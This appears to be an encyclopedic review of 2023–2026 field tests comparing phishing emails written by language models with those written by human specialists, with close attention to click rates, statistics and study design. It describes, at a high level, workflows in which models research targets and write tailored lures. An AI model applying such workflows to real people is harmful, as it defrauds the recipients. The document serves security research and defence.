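# Early tests of phishing emails written by language models: IBM X-Force (2023) and Heiding et al. (2023)

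## What a phishing test measures, and what was known before 2023

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a message posing as someone the recipient trusts, such as a bank or an employer, to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or give up information. In bulk phishing, the attacker sends the same message to thousands of addresses. Spear phishing is aimed at a particular person or organisation and takes far more time, because the attacker has to research the target and write a message to fit.

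ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, looked likely to change that. It writes fluent text on almost any subject in seconds, so it might let attackers tailor phishing emails with little more effort than bulk phishing takes. In 2023 two groups tested model-written phishing on real people. X-Force, IBM's security research arm, sent model-written and human-written emails to the employees of one company. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, ran a similar test on volunteers around a university. Both groups mainly counted clicks.

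### From target to theft

A phishing attack has six steps. The attacker chooses targets, collects public information about them (which security staff call open-source intelligence, or OSINT), and writes the email. Writing includes choosing a lure, the story meant to get the recipient to click, such as a staff survey or a gift card. The email then has to get past the spam filter into the inbox, and the recipient has to click. Finally, the attacker has to turn the click into money or access, for example with a fake login page that captures a password.

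Many organisations send their staff simulated phishing emails, which are harmless, to measure or train their responses. The usual score is the click rate. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), a manual from the US standards agency for people who run these exercises, defines it as the number of people who clicked divided by the number who were sent the email, so someone on holiday who never opens the email counts as having resisted it.

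The click rate therefore measures the fifth step directly, and the writing and the research behind it indirectly. It reflects little of the first step, because the targets come from a staff list or sign-up sheet. It usually doesn't reflect delivery at all, because the testers exempt their own messages from the filter. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing of nearly 20,000 employees at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Its security team put the test emails on a list that Microsoft's mail filter lets through. In each of two months, the team got the settings wrong for one group of employees, and the filter quarantined nearly all of that group's test emails. Real attackers work hard to get past the filter, but a test that skips it cannot show whether a model's emails would fare better or worse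 against it than a specialist's.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large US research university, with 192,840 emails. Employees clicked on 12.47% of them. In the campaigns that asked for login details after the click, 2.99% of employees handed them over. The two averages cover different sets of campaigns, so they give only a rough idea of how often a click led someone to hand over login details, but most clicks evidently did not.

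In another respect, a click rate understates the danger. In the hospital study, about a tenth of the staff clicked in a typical exercise, but 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. An attacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once has better odds than any single click rate suggests. The cost of each attempt therefore matters as much as its chance of success, and a click rate doesn't measure cost.

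### Why click rates from different tests do not compare

A phishing test with a 30% click rate did not necessarily use better-written emails than one with an 11% click rate, because click rates also vary widely with an email's theme. Ho and colleagues tested ten phishing emails within the same hospital workforce, and the click rates ranged from 1.82% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.80% for one about vacation policy. An email about enrolling for benefits drew only 7.62%, though one might expect it to do about as well as the one about vacation policy.

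Click rates also varied with the lure in a study of students. Goel, Williams and Dincelli (2017), in *Got Phished?*, sent fictitious phishing emails to 7,225 undergraduates. Some emails played on the fear of losing something, such as a course registration or tuition assistance, and others on the hope of gaining something, such as an iPad or a gift card. In their review of the literature, Hydari and colleagues report a click rate of 37.3% for the threat to course registration, against an average of 13.3% across all eight versions. If the eight groups were of equal size, the other seven versions averaged just under 10%.

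If a researcher had given the registration lure to a language model and one of the other seven to a human specialist, the model would probably have looked almost four times as persuasive, even if its writing had nothing to do with the difference.

Dawkins and Jacobs describe a way to score the difficulty of an email before anyone sends it. One half of their Phish Scale is a count of cues, the features that may give a phish away. There are 23 kinds, among them spelling mistakes, generic greetings and link text that hides the real address. Fewer cues make for a harder email. The other half, premise alignment, measures how well the story fits the people who receive it. The tester scores five elements from 0 to 8, in steps of two:

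- E1: the email mimics a workplace process
- E2: it is relevant to the recipient's work
- E3: it fits other current situations or events
- E4: it raises worry about the consequences of not clicking
- E5: the recipients have had training or warnings about this sort of email

Premise alignment = E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 − E5

An alignment of 18 or more is strong, 11 to 17 is medium, and 10 or below is weak. If an email scores 6 on each of the first four elements and has a middling number of cues, its alignment for staff with no training is 24, and the scale rates it "very difficult" to detect. For staff with the most thorough training, the same email has an alignment of 24 − 8 = 16 and is rated "moderately difficult".

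The scale also separates clean writing from premise alignment, which people conflate when they talk about model-written phishing. Correct spelling and grammar, the advantage people most often credit to language models, removes one of 23 kinds of cue. Premise alignment comes from knowing the recipients, so a person who gives a model a well-chosen lure has already supplied much of what makes the email convincing.

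How much training lowers click rates is disputed. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, found in early 2023 that over 14% of its less trained users clicked, against 2–4% of experienced ones. But those users were not randomly assigned to more or less training, and people who stick with a training programme may be more careful to begin with. The hospital did assign training at random, and its trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The programmes differed, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other, but a good part of Hoxhunt's gap probably comes from differences between the users rather than from the training. The cause makes little difference when comparing tests, because users like Hoxhunt's experienced ones will click less often than users like its less trained ones, whoever wrote the email.

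The sender also matters, but the effect varies. Among the studies that Hydari and colleagues review, one with 595 undergraduates found more clicks when the email came from a known source. Cues of authority raised clicks among some 62,000 employees of a British public body, but lowered compliance among 2,624 students at a university in the American Midwest. The Midwestern study counted people who submitted their login details rather than clicks.

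The only safe comparison, then, is between groups within a single test, formed at random from the same pool of people. Researchers call these groups arms. Each arm gets a different kind of email, and everything else is kept as similar as possible.

### Reading a difference between two arms

Suppose 100 people receive a model's email and 20 click, while another 100 receive a specialist's email and 30 click. The gap is 10 percentage points (30% minus 20%), but the specialist also got 50% more clicks. Both figures are correct but sound very different, so it helps to check which one a headline uses.

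A confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with a result, given the number of people tested. For these figures, with 200 people in total, the usual 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the specialist may be far ahead or the model may be slightly ahead. With 1,000 people in each arm and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 14 points, leaving little doubt that the specialist is ahead.

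Detecting a small difference therefore takes many participants. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. Heiding and colleagues expected a large effect, so they settled on 100 to 125 participants in total. A test of that size can easily miss a moderate difference, though it will find a huge one.

If each arm contains a single email, the confidence interval describes only how people respond to those two emails, however many people are tested. It cannot show how they would have responded to a different email from the model or the specialist. In the hospital data, the dress-code email beat the benefits-enrolment email by 20 points, a difference far too big to be due to chance, but nobody would take it as evidence about who wrote them. Each arm should have several emails, so that one unusually effective lure cannot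 decide the result, and preferably both writers should be given the same lures.

### Model-written phishing before the two tests

By mid-2023, a few papers had studied phishing with language models, but most went no further than generating the emails. In a well-known paper from May 2023, Julian Hazell used OpenAI's models to write spear phishing messages but sent none. Heiding and colleagues reviewed several such papers, covering OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and noted that none had tested the emails on real recipients. There are good ethical reasons not to, but a paper without such a test can show only that a model will write a plausible email. If a researcher who knows the email's purpose finds it plausible, that is weak evidence of how a busy employee will respond.

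At the Black Hat security conference in August 2021, a team from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, presented a test in which it had sent phishing emails written with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In *Turing in a Box*, Lim, Tan and colleagues (2021) describe how they fed public information about each target into a commercial personality-analysis service and used the resulting advice to instruct GPT-3. They compared this workflow with their usual manual one in three authorised exercises, with 25, 117 and 10 targets for each workflow. (The magazine Entrepreneur put the total at more than 200 colleagues.) According to SC Media, the team told the conference that the AI workflow had done clearly better in two of the exercises and slightly worse in the third.

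This result in GPT-3's favor, two years before the better-known tests, is weaker than it looks. GPT-3's drafts were unreliable, and the team had to select and edit them; one sample draft contained an invented link and a wrong date. The tests therefore compared two whole workflows, of which the writing was one part. The samples were also small, and in the smallest exercise a single click changed the rate by ten percentage points.

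The talk's most striking figure, a click rate of up to 60% with personalised emails, is also hard to interpret. These emails went only to people whom a first stage had picked out as susceptible. In the exercise concerned there were five of them, so 60% would be three people. The manual workflow had done so poorly in the first stage that the team ran no personalised round with it, so there is no manual click rate for comparison.

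Hoxhunt ran a much larger test, which it published in March 2023. Its specialists and ChatGPT each had an afternoon to write emails from the same starting prompts, and the company sent the resulting four pairs to 53,127 users in more than 100 countries. The specialists' emails drew clicks from 4.2% of recipients and ChatGPT's from 2.9%. That is a gap of 1.3 percentage points, or about 45% more clicks for the humans. (Hoxhunt also describes the lead as 69%, which appears to be a slip: 2.9 is 69% of 4.2.)

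If half the users received each kind of email, chance would shift the gap by only about 0.3 points either way, so the specialists' lead among these eight emails was real. Pairing the emails by prompt was also good design because it kept the lure from favouring either side. But four pairs is a small sample. The company said it had not yet worked out how to prompt the model well, and it ran the test before OpenAI released GPT-4. It also had a commercial interest in its conclusion that customers who keep up their training have reason to stay calm.

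Academic researchers were also studying phishing emails written by language models. *How well does GPT phish people?* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2023), presented at a security workshop in Delft that July, considered cognitive biases and feedback. By then the two largest claims on record conflicted. A government team had found that edited GPT-3 emails beat its own manual work in tests on a few dozen to a hundred-odd targets at a time, while a training company had found that its specialists beat ChatGPT across tens of thousands of targets. It was still unclear whether people would click as often on an email from a then-current model as on one from a specialist.

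## A field test on employees: IBM X-Force, 2023

In October 2023, X-Force published a test of that question. Stephanie Carruthers, IBM's "chief people hacker", ran it at a global healthcare company with about 1,600 employees. Half of them got an email written with ChatGPT, and the other half got one written by her team of social engineers, whose job is to find clients' weak spots by tricking people.

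### The two emails

According to IBM, the team used five prompts to get the email from ChatGPT. The team first asked what worries people who work in healthcare, and the answers included career advancement and job stability. It used the next two prompts to choose methods of persuasion: trust, authority and social proof (the impression that other people are already doing something), and marketing techniques such as personalisation. The fourth prompt was for choosing a sender, a human resources manager inside the company, and the fifth was for writing the email, with career advancement as the lure. None of the prompts included research on the company.

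The specialists began by reading the company's blog, LinkedIn and Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. They learned that the company had recently launched a wellness programme that staff liked, and they found out who managed it. Their email invited employees to fill in a short survey by a deadline that week, and included a genuine link to a project the company had just finished. X-Force normally considers surveys a risky lure because people ignore or distrust them, but the team decided that its research made this one worth the risk.

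ChatGPT's email took five minutes to produce, whereas the team usually needs about 16 hours.

### A lead of about 24 clicks

IBM's account describes the result as a narrow win for the humans but doesn't give the click rates. Axios' *ChatGPT-written phishing emails are already scary good* and an article by TechRepublic (2023) both report 14% for the specialists' email and 11% for ChatGPT's. The specialists' rate was 3 percentage points higher, or about 27% higher in relative terms, though TechRepublic describes it as a "3% better click rate".

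With 800 people in each arm, that is about 112 clicks against 88. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −0.2 to 6.2 percentage points. If the two emails were equally effective, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The specialists' email was probably better, but the test does not firmly establish this.

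The test was also too small to show whether the difference in click rates was real. If the true rates were exactly 14% and 11%, a test with 800 people per arm would have only about a 44% chance of producing a statistically significant result. It would need about 1,900 per arm for an 80% chance. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because rates reported as 14% and 11% could differ by anywhere from 2 to 4 points. A 4-point gap would be statistically significant, but a 2-point gap would be far from it.

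Employees also reported ChatGPT's email as suspicious more often, by 59% to 51% according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat doesn't say what these are percentages of, and it would be unusual for more than half of a workforce to report an email. If they are shares of everyone who received each email, the confidence interval for the gap is about 3 to 13 points, which makes the reports better evidence than the clicks that ChatGPT's email was the weaker one. Reports also matter in practice because an early one gives the security team a chance to remove the email from other people's inboxes.

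TechRepublic reports that the company's usual click rate in phishing tests was 8% and that X-Force's average was 18%. ChatGPT's email therefore had a higher click rate than the company's usual tests, while the specialists' email was below X-Force's average. Neither comparison is much evidence of how well the emails were written. The company tests its staff every month with emails made from templates, which TechRepublic suggests is why its usual rate is low, and X-Force's average comes from other emails sent to other people.

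### Why the specialists' email may have done better

IBM attributes the specialists' lead to emotional intelligence, personalisation and a shorter subject line. Each arm used only one email, so the test cannot separate the effects of these factors from one another or from those of other differences between the emails, such as the lure. In the hospital study, changing the lure shifted the click rate by far more than 3 percentage points.

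IBM's examples also suggest a simpler explanation, that much of what it describes as human skill was information the specialists had and ChatGPT did not. To illustrate emotional intelligence, IBM says that the specialists chose something real within the company, while ChatGPT chose a broad topic. But the specialists had to know about the wellness programme to choose it. IBM's examples of personalisation are the recipient's name, which any mailing software can insert, and a reference to a real organisation. Carruthers told TechRepublic that the project had not tried using AI for the background research.

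The test therefore compared specialists who had research to work from with a model that had none, and the model came within 3 percentage points. If both had worked from the same research, the gap might have closed, or the specialists might have used it better and widened their lead.

The specialists' subject line had three words and ChatGPT's had about eight. IBM advises staff to treat longer emails as a possible sign of AI writing, but a single pair of emails is weak evidence for that, and a model will write a shorter email if asked. In IBM's account, Carruthers found ChatGPT's email "fairly persuasive", but she told Axios that it felt "cold and robotic". Unlike the employees, she knew that ChatGPT had written it.

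ChatGPT also had expert help. The team developed its five prompts through trial and refinement, and Carruthers has nearly a decade of experience in social engineering. She told Axios that the tool would probably speed up experienced hackers rather than give new skills to beginners, who would not know what to ask for. The 11% click rate therefore reflects expert prompting, and the test does not show how a novice would have done.

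### One company, and an unexplained split

The recipients in IBM's test were employees who had not signed up for a study, and the emails reached them at work, among the rest of their mail. This setting is a major strength of the test, because volunteers may read their email differently, and a researcher can't easily tell by how much.

However, the test covered only one company. Three had agreed to take part, but two withdrew after reading both emails because they expected too many of their staff to click. (Axios says they withdrew because of ChatGPT's email.) Their reaction suggests both emails looked convincing to professionals. The remaining company may also have been the one most confident in its staff, which would lower both click rates without obviously favouring either email.

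How IBM split the company's staff matters more. IBM calls the test an A/B test, which normally means assigning people to the two groups at random, but it doesn't describe how it formed them. If, say, one email went mainly to hospital staff and the other mainly to office staff, a difference in their habits could easily produce a gap of 3 points.

The result suited IBM, which also sells security services, because it showed that the company's specialists were still ahead but that the threat was growing. This is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, but it makes it more unfortunate that IBM published the test as a blog post, without the raw counts.

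### Larger tests on employees

Later tests have not consistently confirmed IBM's finding that human-written phishing emails outperform AI-written ones. Human-written emails had no lead in a large university test that gave the human and AI writers the same short brief. They had a much larger lead than in IBM's test when a specialist tailored each email to one person and the AI-written emails came from small open models. One vendor has since reported that AI-written emails did better.

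The test with the shared brief covered 9,129 employees of a large US university. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, gave identical instructions to GPT-4 and to a communications professional. They were studying lateral phishing, in which the attacker writes from a hijacked account inside the organisation, so the emails appeared to come from internal addresses. Each writer produced one email on each of three themes, and about 1,500 people received each email. The click rates were:

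| Theme | Human | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request about professional development | 21.67% | 21.34% |
| Eyewear for a coming solar eclipse | 6.66% | 10.34% |
| Offer of remote work | 4.47% | 4.84% |
| All three | 10.92% | 12.15% |

Only the eclipse emails show a clear difference, and it favours GPT-4. The paper also reports the overall gap as statistically significant, but its test statistic of 1.84 gives a p-value of about 0.07. The evidence that the model did better here is therefore almost exactly as strong as IBM's evidence that the humans did. The theme mattered far more than the writer. The supervisor's request drew clicks from more than one in five people and the job offer from fewer than one in twenty, whoever wrote them.

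These results contradict IBM's less directly than they seem to. The human writer was a professional communicator rather than a phishing specialist, and had no input into the choice of lure. The researchers also adjusted the human drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject matter, personalisation and urgency. This made the comparison of wording cleaner, but it removed the choices that probably helped IBM's specialists most.

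A German university allowed a test that kept more of those choices. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 of the university's employees, who knew that a phishing exercise was coming but not when. In the generic part of the test, 4.1% of recipients clicked on a password email that a person had adapted from earlier training, and 3.7% clicked on a survey invitation written by GPT-4o, a difference too small to show which email worked better.

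For the personalised part, an automated system searched the web for 3,310 employees and wrote each of them a different email. Working from the same material as the models, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing did the same by hand for 100 others, chosen at random from the employees with public information online. The hand-written emails drew clicks from 24.2% of recipients and the automated ones from 10.0%. Despite the small human arm, the 95% interval for the gap is about 6 to 23 points. Each arm also had many different emails, unlike in IBM's test.

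This is the best support for IBM's ordering, but for secrecy and privacy, the automated system used small open models on the researchers' own machines. ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets in an informal trial, so a stronger model might well have narrowed the gap.

More information did not reliably help these models either. Among the third of employees with the shortest profiles, 12.7% clicked on the automated emails, compared with 6.3% among the third with the longest. The researchers found that the models paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details when they had more material. People with a large public presence may also be warier, though their response to the generic emails showed no clear sign of this. If ChatGPT in 2023 had the same weakness as these models, X-Force's research on the wellness programme might have helped it less than one would expect.

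Czybik and colleagues also review a study by Weinz and colleagues, who sent phishing emails to 36,699 people at three Central European companies with fewer than 250, about 1,500 and more than 30,000 employees. Click rates exceeded 30% in some cases, particularly at the smaller companies. In this study the model did get research on the company, and it wrote a staff survey based on the company's public posts and press releases. At the company with about 1,500 employees, which trains its staff every year, about 21% of recipients visited the linked page and about 10% entered their login details.

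The study shows that a model with some company research can fool trained staff. It is weaker evidence on whether a specialist would have fooled more of them, because no specialist wrote a rival survey, and the researchers designed the other two emails mainly to compare a button with a QR code. The highest click rates also call for some caution, because the smallest company received only 60 emails, about 20 of each kind, and the study's main measure raises the rates by leaving out people who never opened the email.

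The reversal comes from vendor data published by Hoxhunt, the training company whose specialists beat ChatGPT by 4.2% to 2.9% in March 2023. *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports that the humans' lead had shrunk to 2.3% against 2.1% by November 2024, and that the AI emails were ahead by 2.78% to 2.25% in March 2025. Hoxhunt sent 70,000 AI emails in each of the two later rounds. If it sent a roughly similar number of human-written emails, chance cannot plausibly explain the final gap.

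But the AI side of the comparison had changed a great deal. In 2023 Hoxhunt gave ChatGPT a single prompt. By late 2024 it was using an AI agent, a system built around a model, and kept refining it. The agent was given each recipient's role and country. Its tasks included improving attacks that people had written, so some of the "AI" emails were partly human-written. Hoxhunt sells the agent and advertises it at the end of the report.

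Hoxhunt says its AI improved by 55% relative to its human teams, counting from 31% behind to 24% ahead. But Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) traces each side's click rate separately and shows that the AI rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023, while the human rate fell by almost half. Hoxhunt warns against comparing the rates across years, because its method changed. The human emails may have got worse, or the users may have got better at spotting them, and the published figures cannot show which.

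## Experiments on volunteers: Heiding et al., 2023, and the 2024 repeat

Heiding and colleagues posted their results in August 2023, two months before IBM published its test. 69% of recipients clicked in the email the researchers wrote by hand, following guidelines called the V-Triad, compared with 30% for GPT-4's email. The human-written email also did better in IBM's test at a healthcare company, but by a much smaller margin.

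The V-Triad comes from *The Weakest Link*, a 2022 book by Arun Vishwanath, one of the study's authors, who based it on real phishing emails and other deceptive content. It has three parts. Credibility is whether an email looks genuine, which depends on things like a familiar brand, the recipient's name and clean spelling. Compatibility is whether it makes sense for this person to get this email now. A link to next semester's timetable may fool a student who is waiting for one, but not a student at another university, however genuine it looks. Premise alignment in the NIST scale is much the same idea. Customizability is whether the email, or the website behind it, behaves as the recipient expects. Marketing emails usually have an unsubscribe link, so a fake one should too.

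### Four versions of a gift-card offer

The researchers recruited volunteers through flyers and mailing lists around a university and promised each a $5 Amazon gift card. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, but did not mention phishing or say they would track clicks. After removing bots and duplicate sign-ups, they randomly assigned the remaining 112 people to four groups of about 28.

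The volunteers had also answered questions about their hobbies, shopping and newsletters. Their answers had little in common, and the researchers wanted every arm to get the same lure, so they settled on a $25 Starbucks gift card. Over 60% of the volunteers had named Amazon as a brand they had recently bought from, while a little over 5% had named Starbucks. The emails contained little that was personal, so the term "spear phishing" fits them only loosely.

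The first arm got an existing scam email aimed at Starbucks customers, and the second got one written by GPT-4. The third got an email that the researchers wrote themselves using the V-Triad. It was short, addressed the recipient by name, mentioned the university, and had a logo, a button and an unsubscribe link. The fourth got a hybrid email, for which the researchers had GPT-4 retry until the text read well and named the university, then added a logo. Anyone who did not click got the same email again three days later, so the click rates include clicks on either sending.

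Heiding and colleagues had planned a larger study and expected a different result. In an abstract for the security conference SEC-T, they described a test on 200 people and predicted that GPT-4 would draw about as many clicks as the V-Triad and that the hybrid would do significantly better than GPT-4 alone.

### Two sets of click rates

Only 77 of the 112 volunteers answered the follow-up emails and claimed their gift card. The researchers suspected that some of the others rarely checked their email, so they published two sets of click rates, one for all volunteers and one that leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered the follow-up survey.

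| Email | Everyone | After the exclusion | People removed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scam | 19% | 28% | 9 of 28 |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% | 9 of 28 |
| V-Triad | 69% | 79% | 4 of 28 |
| Hybrid | 43% | 81% | 13 of 28 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The exclusion removed no one who clicked, so dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives the share of each arm that remained. For the hybrid arm, 43/81 is about 0.53, or 15 of 28 people, so about 13 were excluded. The four estimates add up to 35, the number of people who did not answer.

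In *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, the journal version of the study, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2024) write that the hybrid approach performed "as well or better" than humans. This claim depends entirely on the exclusion. The hybrid was 26 points behind the V-Triad email with everyone counted (95% confidence interval about 1 to 51 points) and 2 points ahead after the exclusion.

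The exclusion also removed a much larger share of the people who had not clicked from the hybrid arm (about 13 of 16) than from the other three arms (roughly two in five). If it had removed two in five from the hybrid arm as well, the hybrid's click rate would have been about 56%, well below the V-Triad's 79%.

The figures for all volunteers are safer because they keep the arms as randomly assigned. Some volunteers may never have seen the email, but random assignment should have spread them fairly evenly, and the V-Triad arm lost only about four people in total. Many of the 13 probably saw the hybrid email and ignored both it and the survey. If so, they resisted the phishing attempt and should be counted.

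On those figures, the V-Triad email clearly outperformed GPT-4's. It led by 39 points, with an interval of about 15 to 63, and the lead was still clear after the exclusion, at 35 points. GPT-4's email led the existing scam by 11 points, or about three clicks, with an interval of about −11 to 33. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that GPT-4 wrote a better phishing email than an ordinary scammer had.

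The team's first prediction was wrong. The second is undecided, because the hybrid's 13-point lead over GPT-4 could easily be due to chance when all participants are counted. Recruiting the planned 200 people would have narrowed the intervals by about a quarter, not enough to show whether either of the two smaller gaps was real.

### Equal conditions, unequal emails

The interval for the V-Triad's lead starts at 15 points, far above the 6 points where IBM's ends, so chance does not explain why the two tests differ so much. The emails might explain it. Each arm again had only one, and GPT-4's was not a strong example of what the model could do, because it left out the name of the university. The researchers remarked that a minor correction to the request would fix this, as it did for the hybrid, but they sent the email as it was.

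The final prompts for the GPT-4 and hybrid emails were almost identical, so what the V-Triad added to the hybrid was mostly repeated prompting, a person's judgement about which draft to keep, and a logo. To claim the gift card, the hybrid email asked people to sign in with their university account, while the V-Triad email asked for a Starbucks account. This difference might matter, because some people willing to sign in with a Starbucks account might wonder why a coffee chain was asking for their university login.

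The emails had other oddities. A footer explained that the email was part of a research study and did not come from Starbucks. The sender's address was a personal Gmail account, which eight volunteers later called strange. Heiding and colleagues argue that the footer and sender were the same in all four arms, so they should not have affected the differences between arms much. They add that only one volunteer mentioned the footer.

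This answer is good but limited. The click rates are still weak evidence of how often people outside such a study would click, and the logo and wording were still not the same in every arm. A shared condition can also help one email more than another. All the volunteers were expecting a gift card from a university study. An email offering a gift card to students of that university fits this expectation better than one that never mentions the university, so the promised gift card may have helped the V-Triad and hybrid emails more than GPT-4's.

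The volunteers' explanations don't establish which features of the emails mattered. Some said they clicked because they wanted the gift card, and others said they didn't click because companies never give things away.

### A 60% headline

The study's main result became hard to see when it was presented to a wider audience. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024), a Harvard Business Review article, gives click rates of 37% for GPT-4, 74% for the V-Triad and 62% for the hybrid. Each figure is the midpoint between a rate that counts everyone and a rate that leaves out a third of them. Averaging the two does not produce a better estimate of anything, and it carries half of the hybrid's inflated rate into the result.

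The article's opening summary, however, claims that 60% of participants fell for "AI-automated" phishing, and calls this comparable to the success of human experts. The only figure near 60% in the article is for the hybrid email, which it labels "semi-automated". The email it labels automated got 37%, half the rate of the human-written one. Someone who read only the summary would think AI had already matched human experts in 2023.

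### The 2024 repeat

A year later, the group did get a tie. The result first appeared in a December 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, in February 2026.

This time the researchers automated the background research as well as the writing. For each target, a system built on GPT-4o searched the web and compiled a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, used it to write an individual email. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and sufficient. They again recruited volunteers around universities, 101 of them, and split them at random into four arms:

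| Email | Click rate | Clicks (from the percentages) |
|---|---|---|
| Control (adapted spam) | 12% | 3 of 26 |
| Human experts | 54% | 13 of 24 |
| Fully automated | 54% | 14 of 26 |
| Hybrid | 56% | 14 of 25 |

All three tailored approaches clearly beat the control. The automated emails led it by about 42 points, with an interval from about 20 to 65. The tie between the humans and the automated system is much less certain because there were so few participants. The interval for that gap extends about 28 points in either direction, so either could actually be well ahead.

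A formatting mistake makes the tie even less reliable. In 11 of the 24 human emails, a link meant to cover a few words ran through the rest of the text, creating a linked block several lines long. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (about 73%), compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended (38%).

Heiding and colleagues compare the 72% for the faulty emails with the arm's overall 54%. They suggest that the block may have drawn attention or that the error may have made the email seem more human, but say the difference may also be noise. The 38% for the emails without the fault is a better comparison, because the overall rate includes the faulty ones, but even that 34-point gap is not statistically significant in so small a group (p ≈ 0.12). Still, a link that fills several lines is easier to click, on purpose or by accident. If the fault did raise the click rate, the human email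 tied with the automated ones only because of it, and would have done worse as designed.

The test may also have underestimated human-written phishing. The researchers wrote a single email for all participants assigned a human-written one, an invitation to apply for a cross-disciplinary research project, supposedly from an eminent academic. They followed the V-Triad, whose parts the 2026 paper calls visibility, vulnerability and volatility, and Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion. The email suited people at universities in general, whereas each automated email drew on one person's work and interests. So the test did not show whether an automated system can match a specialist who researches each target. When Czybik and colleagues had a researcher do this by hand, the human-written emails were far more effective than the automated ones, though the models were weaker than those in this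 test.

For the same reason, the two studies do not measure how much the models improved between 2023 and 2024. The model changed, but so did the lure, the volunteers and the amount of research behind the AI emails, and the click rate for human-written emails fell from 69% to 54%. Heiding and colleagues also compared the share of AI emails that they would not have wanted to edit, which rose from 25% to 71%. But they did the grading themselves, and every 2023 figure is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that the 2023 figures are based on only four emails.

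In the hybrid arm, two of the researchers checked each automated email and could change it. They edited the text of 48% of the emails, mostly by a word or a few, and the click rate was 2 points higher than for the fully automated emails. The arm was too small to reveal a modest benefit from editing, but the results show no sign of the large benefit that the 2023 study claimed.

Unlike the hospital's security team, the researchers did not exempt their emails from spam filters, and they report that the filters blocked none of the AI-written emails. They dropped or reworded control emails that the filters blocked in pilot tests, so the control group's 12% applies only to spam that reached the inbox.

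In both AI arms, about 40% of the people who explained their reaction said the personal content made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the human arm. Two studies from 2026 had similar results, though they measured opinions rather than clicks. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 US workers AI-written phishing emails. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% when the email mentioned only their workplace to 43.0% when it also used details such as a colleague and a shared project, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, by Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), 70 raters found AI emails based on other people's social media posts less suspicious than real phishing emails (2.75 against 4.44 on a five-point scale).

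### Chatbots as phishing detectors

Both of the group's studies also tested whether language models can recognise phishing. In 2023 the researchers gave 20 emails to four chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Bard, and ChatLLaMA, which uses a model from Meta. Sixteen were phishing emails, four of each kind used in the experiment, and four were genuine marketing emails. The chatbots received only the text, without logos or graphics.

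How well the models detected phishing depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked what an email was for, Claude, the best of the four models, recognised malicious intent in three of the four existing scams, but in only one of the four GPT-4 emails and one of the four hybrids. When asked how likely it was that the email was suspicious, it caught all the GPT-4, V-Triad and hybrid emails, and again three of the four scams. A company that uses a model as a filter can always ask the second question. Asking an assistant to summarise an inbox is closer to the first, and the 2023 models offered little protection in that case.

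Asking a model whether an email is suspicious might also make it rate every email as suspicious. Bard raised its estimate by 10 to 20 percentage points each time the researchers repeated the question, until it rated even harmless emails as certainly suspicious. Four genuine emails are too few to measure the rate of false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged a third of genuine emails would still pass all four about one time in five.

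The study's comparison with people is also unreliable. Heiding and colleagues say the models sometimes detected phishing better than humans, but they counted every volunteer who did not click as having detected the phish. That includes people who never opened the email and people who don't like Starbucks.

In the later study, Heiding and colleagues used 381 emails and asked the models directly about suspicion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 genuine ones. It caught every AI-written phishing email, and the ten it missed were ordinary ones from public collections and a researcher's inbox. GPT-4o, given the same question, flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails that the researchers had sent to volunteers. The choice of model now mattered at least as much as the wording of the question. However, the sample of genuine emails was still so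 small that the absence of false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. Even a small fraction of that rate would be a nuisance in an office that receives thousands of genuine emails a day.

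## How much effort the model saved: timings and cost models

The specialists' emails drew more clicks in both of the 2023 tests, but an attacker also cares how much effort each click takes. IBM reported the best-known figures, five minutes of work with ChatGPT against 16 hours for its own team.

### What IBM's two figures include

The 16-hour figure is how long IBM's team generally takes to build a phishing email, not a time it recorded for this one. It includes research on the company, according to TechRepublic, but not setting up the attack infrastructure. The five-minute figure excludes the time spent developing the prompts, and ChatGPT's email involved no research on the company.

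A fairer comparison would include only the time spent writing. IBM doesn't say how the 16 hours divides up, but when Heiding and colleagues later timed themselves on a similar task, research took about 70% of the time. If IBM's team divides its time the same way, it spends about five hours writing, nearly 60 times as long as ChatGPT took. Counting the time spent developing prompts would narrow the gap for a first campaign. But IBM designed its prompts for whole industries, so an attacker could reuse them on the next healthcare company with almost no extra effort.

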